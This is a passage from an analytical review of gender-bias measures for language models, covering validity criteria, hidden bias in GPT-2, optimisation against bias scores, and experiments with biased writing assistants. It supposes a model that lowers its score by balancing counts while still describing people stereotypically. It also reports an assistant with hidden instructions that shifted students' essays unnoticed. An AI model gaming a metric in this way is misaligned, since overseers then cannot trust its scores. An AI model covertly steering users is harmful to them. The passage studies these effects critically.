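A measure could disagree with others and still be the best one available. Bommasani and Liang adapted eight criteria from the social sciences for deciding whether to trust a measure of bias. They applied these criteria to their own measures, including the count of passages that HELM's scores derive from. The table lists the evidence they offer for counts in text.

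| Criterion | Question | Evidence for counts in text |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Are the results plausible? | Seven of eight professions lean the expected way in Wikipedia |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the definition of bias? | An argument that each step does |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with credible measures of the same thing? | Rank correlation of 0.90 with human judgements, for eight professions |
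| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things? | None; they tested word vectors instead |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it help to answer research questions? | An experiment on GPT-2 |
| Consequential validity | Does its use have good effects? | Adoption by HELM |
| Agreement between annotators | Do human judges agree? | Close agreement among five researchers on 40 passages |
| Sensitivity | Do results survive small changes? | Rank correlations of at least 0.84 after changes to the word lists or the formula |

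The evidence is thinnest for the criteria that concern the outside world. For predictive validity, bias in word vectors correlated at 0.83 with employment trends over the twentieth century, and at 0.42 with the 2010 figures for 104 professions. These results may not apply to counts, although the counts by Valentini and colleagues did correlate with workforce shares. HELM adopted the measure, but that doesn't show that using it did any good.

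The high correlation with human judgement also conceals large differences. The next table converts Bommasani and Liang's results for Wikipedia into female shares.

| Profession | Female share, human judges | Female share, automated count |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 0% | 13% |
| Soldier | 3% | 14% |
| Pilot | 8% | 24% |
| Librarian | 40% | 23% |
| Dancer | 67% | 54% |
| Nurse | 87% | 60% |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, so the correlation is high. But nurses are 37 percentage points from an even split in the human judgments and only 10 points from it in the count. Words about other people probably account for much of the gap. Text that a reader would find strongly gendered can therefore produce a nearly equal count.

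### Bias that stays inside the model

Bommasani and Liang's experiment on GPT-2 raises the opposite possibility, that a model contains associations that its text does not reveal. They compared the gender associations of eight professions in GPT-2's training data, in the vectors the model computes from that data, and in 250,000 texts it generated without a prompt. They conclude that the model amplified the bias internally, but that most of the increase did not appear in the generated text, which was marginally less biased than the training data.

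The differences are small and uneven. If positive values mean more bias, average bias is 0.05 higher in the vectors than in the training data, and 0.01 lower in the generated text than in the training data. Five of the eight professions were more biased in the vectors than in the training data. Five were also more biased in the generated text, but large falls for nurse and dancer pulled the average down.

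The comparison also uses two methods. Bommasani and Liang counted words in the training data and generated text, but trained a classifier to imitate human judges for the vectors. Human judges find stronger associations than the count does for most professions, so some of the apparent amplification may come from the change of method.

If hidden associations of this kind exist, they matter little to someone who only reads GPT-2's text, but they matter more to a company that trains the model further for a new purpose. Bommasani and Liang suspect that such training could bring out dormant associations, though they did not test this. An equal count describes the text a model produced under particular conditions, and it may not hold after further training.

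### When developers aim at the score

A score can improve without the underlying problem getting better, especially when developers optimise for it. Bommasani and Liang examined eight published attempts to remove bias from word vectors. Every attempt reduced the bias on the measure its developers had targeted. On Bommasani and Liang's measure, only one reduced it. (They write that the other seven increased it, but their table shows six increases and one result with no change.)

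These attempts altered vectors, so they do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model to produce equal counts. Such a model could lower its association score by making half the engineers in its text women, while still describing them as stereotypically as before. In the published version of the paper, Bommasani and Liang deliberately give no procedure for optimising their measures, because they doubt that doing so would make language technology less harmful. They call the link between measured bias and actual harm tenuous, and recommend studies of users.

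### Does a biased assistant change what people write?

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to read a short biography of a recent graduate and write a career plan for that person. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. The students wrote without AI, with a version of Llama 3.3 instructed to avoid gender stereotypes, or with a version that had hidden instructions to follow them.

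A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic (about ambition, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth or cooperation). Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the recommended career matched the graduate's gender. They counted a career as a match if more than 60 per cent of American workers in that occupation were of the same gender as the graduate.

| Students wrote with | Agentic sentences, male graduate | Agentic sentences, female graduate | Gap in points | Careers that matched the graduate's gender |
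|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 | 71% |

The biased assistant doubled the gap that existed without AI, almost entirely by changing the essays about women. Students who used it recommended a mostly female occupation to 70 per cent of the female graduates, while students who used the neutral assistant did so for 15 per cent. No student in either AI group reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

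A representation score would have missed the effect. The biography fixed the graduate's gender, and the groups wrote about similar numbers of men and women, so the balance of "he" and "she" would probably have changed little. An association score measures which occupations appear alongside each gender, so it might have detected the change in careers but not the loss of agentic language.

The experiment shows that a strong, deliberate bias can reach text that people write with an assistant, but not that the milder bias of an ordinary model does the same. When the assistants wrote essays alone, the gap between men and women was 34 points for the biased version and 2 points for the neutral one. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping, but the difference in career choices between students who used it and students without AI (39 versus 45 per cent)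 could easily be chance.

The experiment also didn't measure beliefs. The students wrote the final essays themselves, but they may have adopted the assistant's suggestions to finish the task without changing their minds about women's careers. Hossain and colleagues write that students can "unknowingly internalize" stereotypes, but showing this would require testing the students later, without the assistant.

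Earlier experiments had mixed results. Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that biased word suggestions made people's stories more stereotyped, but suggestions that ran against the stereotype did not remove it. Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no transfer of gender bias to students' German peer reviews, though their assistant had no measurable bias to pass on. Other experiments measured opinions or decisions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues, mostly without their noticing, and Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that a model's biased recommendations changed hiring decisions. In these two experiments, the assistant favoured a position or recommended a candidate, which a skewed set of stories does not do.

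None of these experiments or the audits that count gendered words or characters has linked a representation or association score to what readers believe about women and men, which careers they consider or whom they hire. It is therefore unknown whether lowering a score from 0.2 to 0.1 would change any of these. A test would need to have some people read many stories from a balanced model and others read many from a skewed one. In the career experiment, each student wrote about only one graduate, so the experiment did not test the repeated exposure that makes a skewed count a concern.
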